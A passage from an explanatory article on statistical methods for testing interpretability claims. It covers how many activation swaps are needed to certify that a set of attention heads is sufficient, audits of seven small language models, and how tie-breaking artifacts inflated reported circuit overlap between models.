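For a set of heads that succeeds about 90% of the time, the standard error of the success rate measured over *n* swaps is √(0.9 × 0.1/*n*), or 0.3/√*n*. On 100 prompts with one swap each, that is 3 percentage points. To tell whether the true rate is above or below the cutoff, the standard error must be small compared with the distance between the true rate and the cutoff. If that distance is halved, the test needs four times as many swaps to keep the error equally small relative to it. For a standard error of half the distance, a set 7.5 points above the cutoff needs 64 swaps,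 and a set 0.5 points above needs 14,400.

He and colleagues prove a lower limit of the same form. Near a cutoff τ, any method that keeps the risk of a false claim below α needs an average of at least about 2τ(1 − τ) × ln(1/α)/distance² swaps. For a 90% cutoff and a 5% risk, this is 0.54/distance². They compared the exact limit with the performance of their own method by placing the cutoff at different distances below the success rate of GPT-2 small's best three heads:

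| Distance below the best set | Lower limit | Median swaps used |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 397 | 4,458 |
| 2 points | 1,441 | 11,080 |
| 1 point | 5,456 | 31,983 |
| 0.5 points | 21,194 | 98,648 |
| 0.25 points | 83,496 | 399,209 |

The last halving of the distance quadruples the number of swaps, as the rule predicts. The first halving multiplies it by only 2.5, probably because many of the swaps at that distance are used to find the best of 470 candidate sets. At the original 90% cutoff, the median was 93,916 swaps for GPT-2 small and 391 for seed 81, whose best pair is much further above the cutoff.

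Researchers usually measure every candidate set on one batch of prompts and report that a set is sufficient if any measured rate exceeds the cutoff. He et al. tested this practice with cutoffs half a percentage point above the best set's true rate, so that every such report was false. The practice led to a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their method made no false claims in 3,600 trials with cutoffs half a point or two points above the best set's true rate.

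### One sufficient set, or none smaller

A model needs exactly three heads if some set of three is sufficient and no smaller set is. One sufficient set of three, which He et al. call a witness, establishes the first condition, whether or not other sets of three are also sufficient.

To test whether any candidate set has a success rate above the cutoff, an experimenter gives each set an evidence score that starts at 1. After each swap, the score changes according to how much better the result fits a success rate above the cutoff than one at or below it. If no set clears the cutoff, the scores don't tend to grow, and the probability that their average ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to fix the number of swaps in advance. They can keep swapping until the average reaches 20 and then claim that at least one set clears the cutoff, with at most a 5% risk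 of making a false claim.

If one set clears the cutoff, its score grows exponentially with the number of swaps, so the swaps needed grow much more slowly than the number of candidate sets. With 470 sets, a single score has to reach about 9,400 to lift the average to 20. The natural logarithm of 9,400 is 9.1, compared with 3.0 for 20, so this takes roughly three times as many swaps as testing that set alone. Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them also controls the risk of a false claim, but in the language models it took 5 to 143 times as many swaps as averaging, because it needs good estimates for all the sets that don't matter.

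The second part of the claim requires ruling out every smaller set. Most are easy to rule out because two failures in a row are enough. A set that succeeds at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row no more than 1% of the time. There are a great many smaller sets, but the risk of wrongly accepting the claim does not grow with their number. This part of the claim is false only if some smaller set reaches the 90% cutoff, and the experimenter would have to rule out that set by mistake to accept the claim.

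### Live audits of seven models

He and colleagues then used the method on models for which they had no table of exact answers. They chose seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families. The tasks were indirect objects, capitals of countries and multiple-choice questions, in 16 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they took these steps:

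1. Search for promising sets of heads on 256 pairs of prompts.
2. Measure the best sets on a further 4,000 pairs (2,000 for the largest model).
3. Record the claims to test, the candidate sets and the expected number of swaps. The claims covered seven cutoffs from 50% to 98%.
4. Run the test on new pairs until the evidence is strong enough or the budget runs out.
5. Measure each successful set again on 5,000 to 20,000 more pairs.

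Of 223 claims that a set of a given size was sufficient, 220 passed, using between 32 and 45,329 swaps each. In the final measurement, every set that passed was above its cutoff. The number of swaps fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the claims that passed. The three failures all involved the smallest model and the 98% cutoff. The sets tested most often for these claims succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time, too close to the cutoff to confirm with a budget of 200,000 swaps.

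All 118 claims that no smaller set was sufficient also passed. At the 90% cutoff, ruling out every head individually took 672 to 2,560 swaps per model, and ruling out every pair took roughly 110,000 to 330,000. In six of the 16 combinations, the two kinds of claim together established the exact number of heads needed. For capitals, that number was two in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in the models with 0.5 and 3 billion. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate on capitals.

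The 220 successful tests used about 335,000 swaps altogether, far fewer than the 8 million used to find and measure the candidates. The guarantees apply only to swaps at the final token and to prompts like those in the tests, which came from a few templates. A different template could involve other heads, as it did for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small.

### Whether two models rank the same heads highest

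In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) examined what it means to say that two models share a circuit. They trained transformers with eight layers of 128 heads to predict the next step of simple logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They found the circuits by ablation, then compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero.

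The ten highest-ranked heads in the two models had an average Jaccard index of 0.666 on prompts that both models got right, and 0.554 on prompts they nearly got right. An index of 0.666 corresponds to having eight of the ten heads in common. But many heads had the same score, and the software listed tied heads in numerical order, so the same low-numbered heads tended to appear on both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to about 0.03 on both sets of prompts.

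They also ranked the heads with a form of integrated gradients applied to individual weights, which produced no ties at the cutoff. With this ranking, the index was 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 for random lists. The ranking carried some information, because ablating its highest-ranked weights did more damage than ablating matched random weights in 16 of 18 cases. Heads with the same number in two models may have different functions, so a low overlap doesn't establish that the models work differently.

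A high overlap can also be misleading. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same model and compared groups of connections, the overlap index was 0.78 to 0.80, close to the minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest. But in the model with 75% of its weights at zero, random selections of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77.
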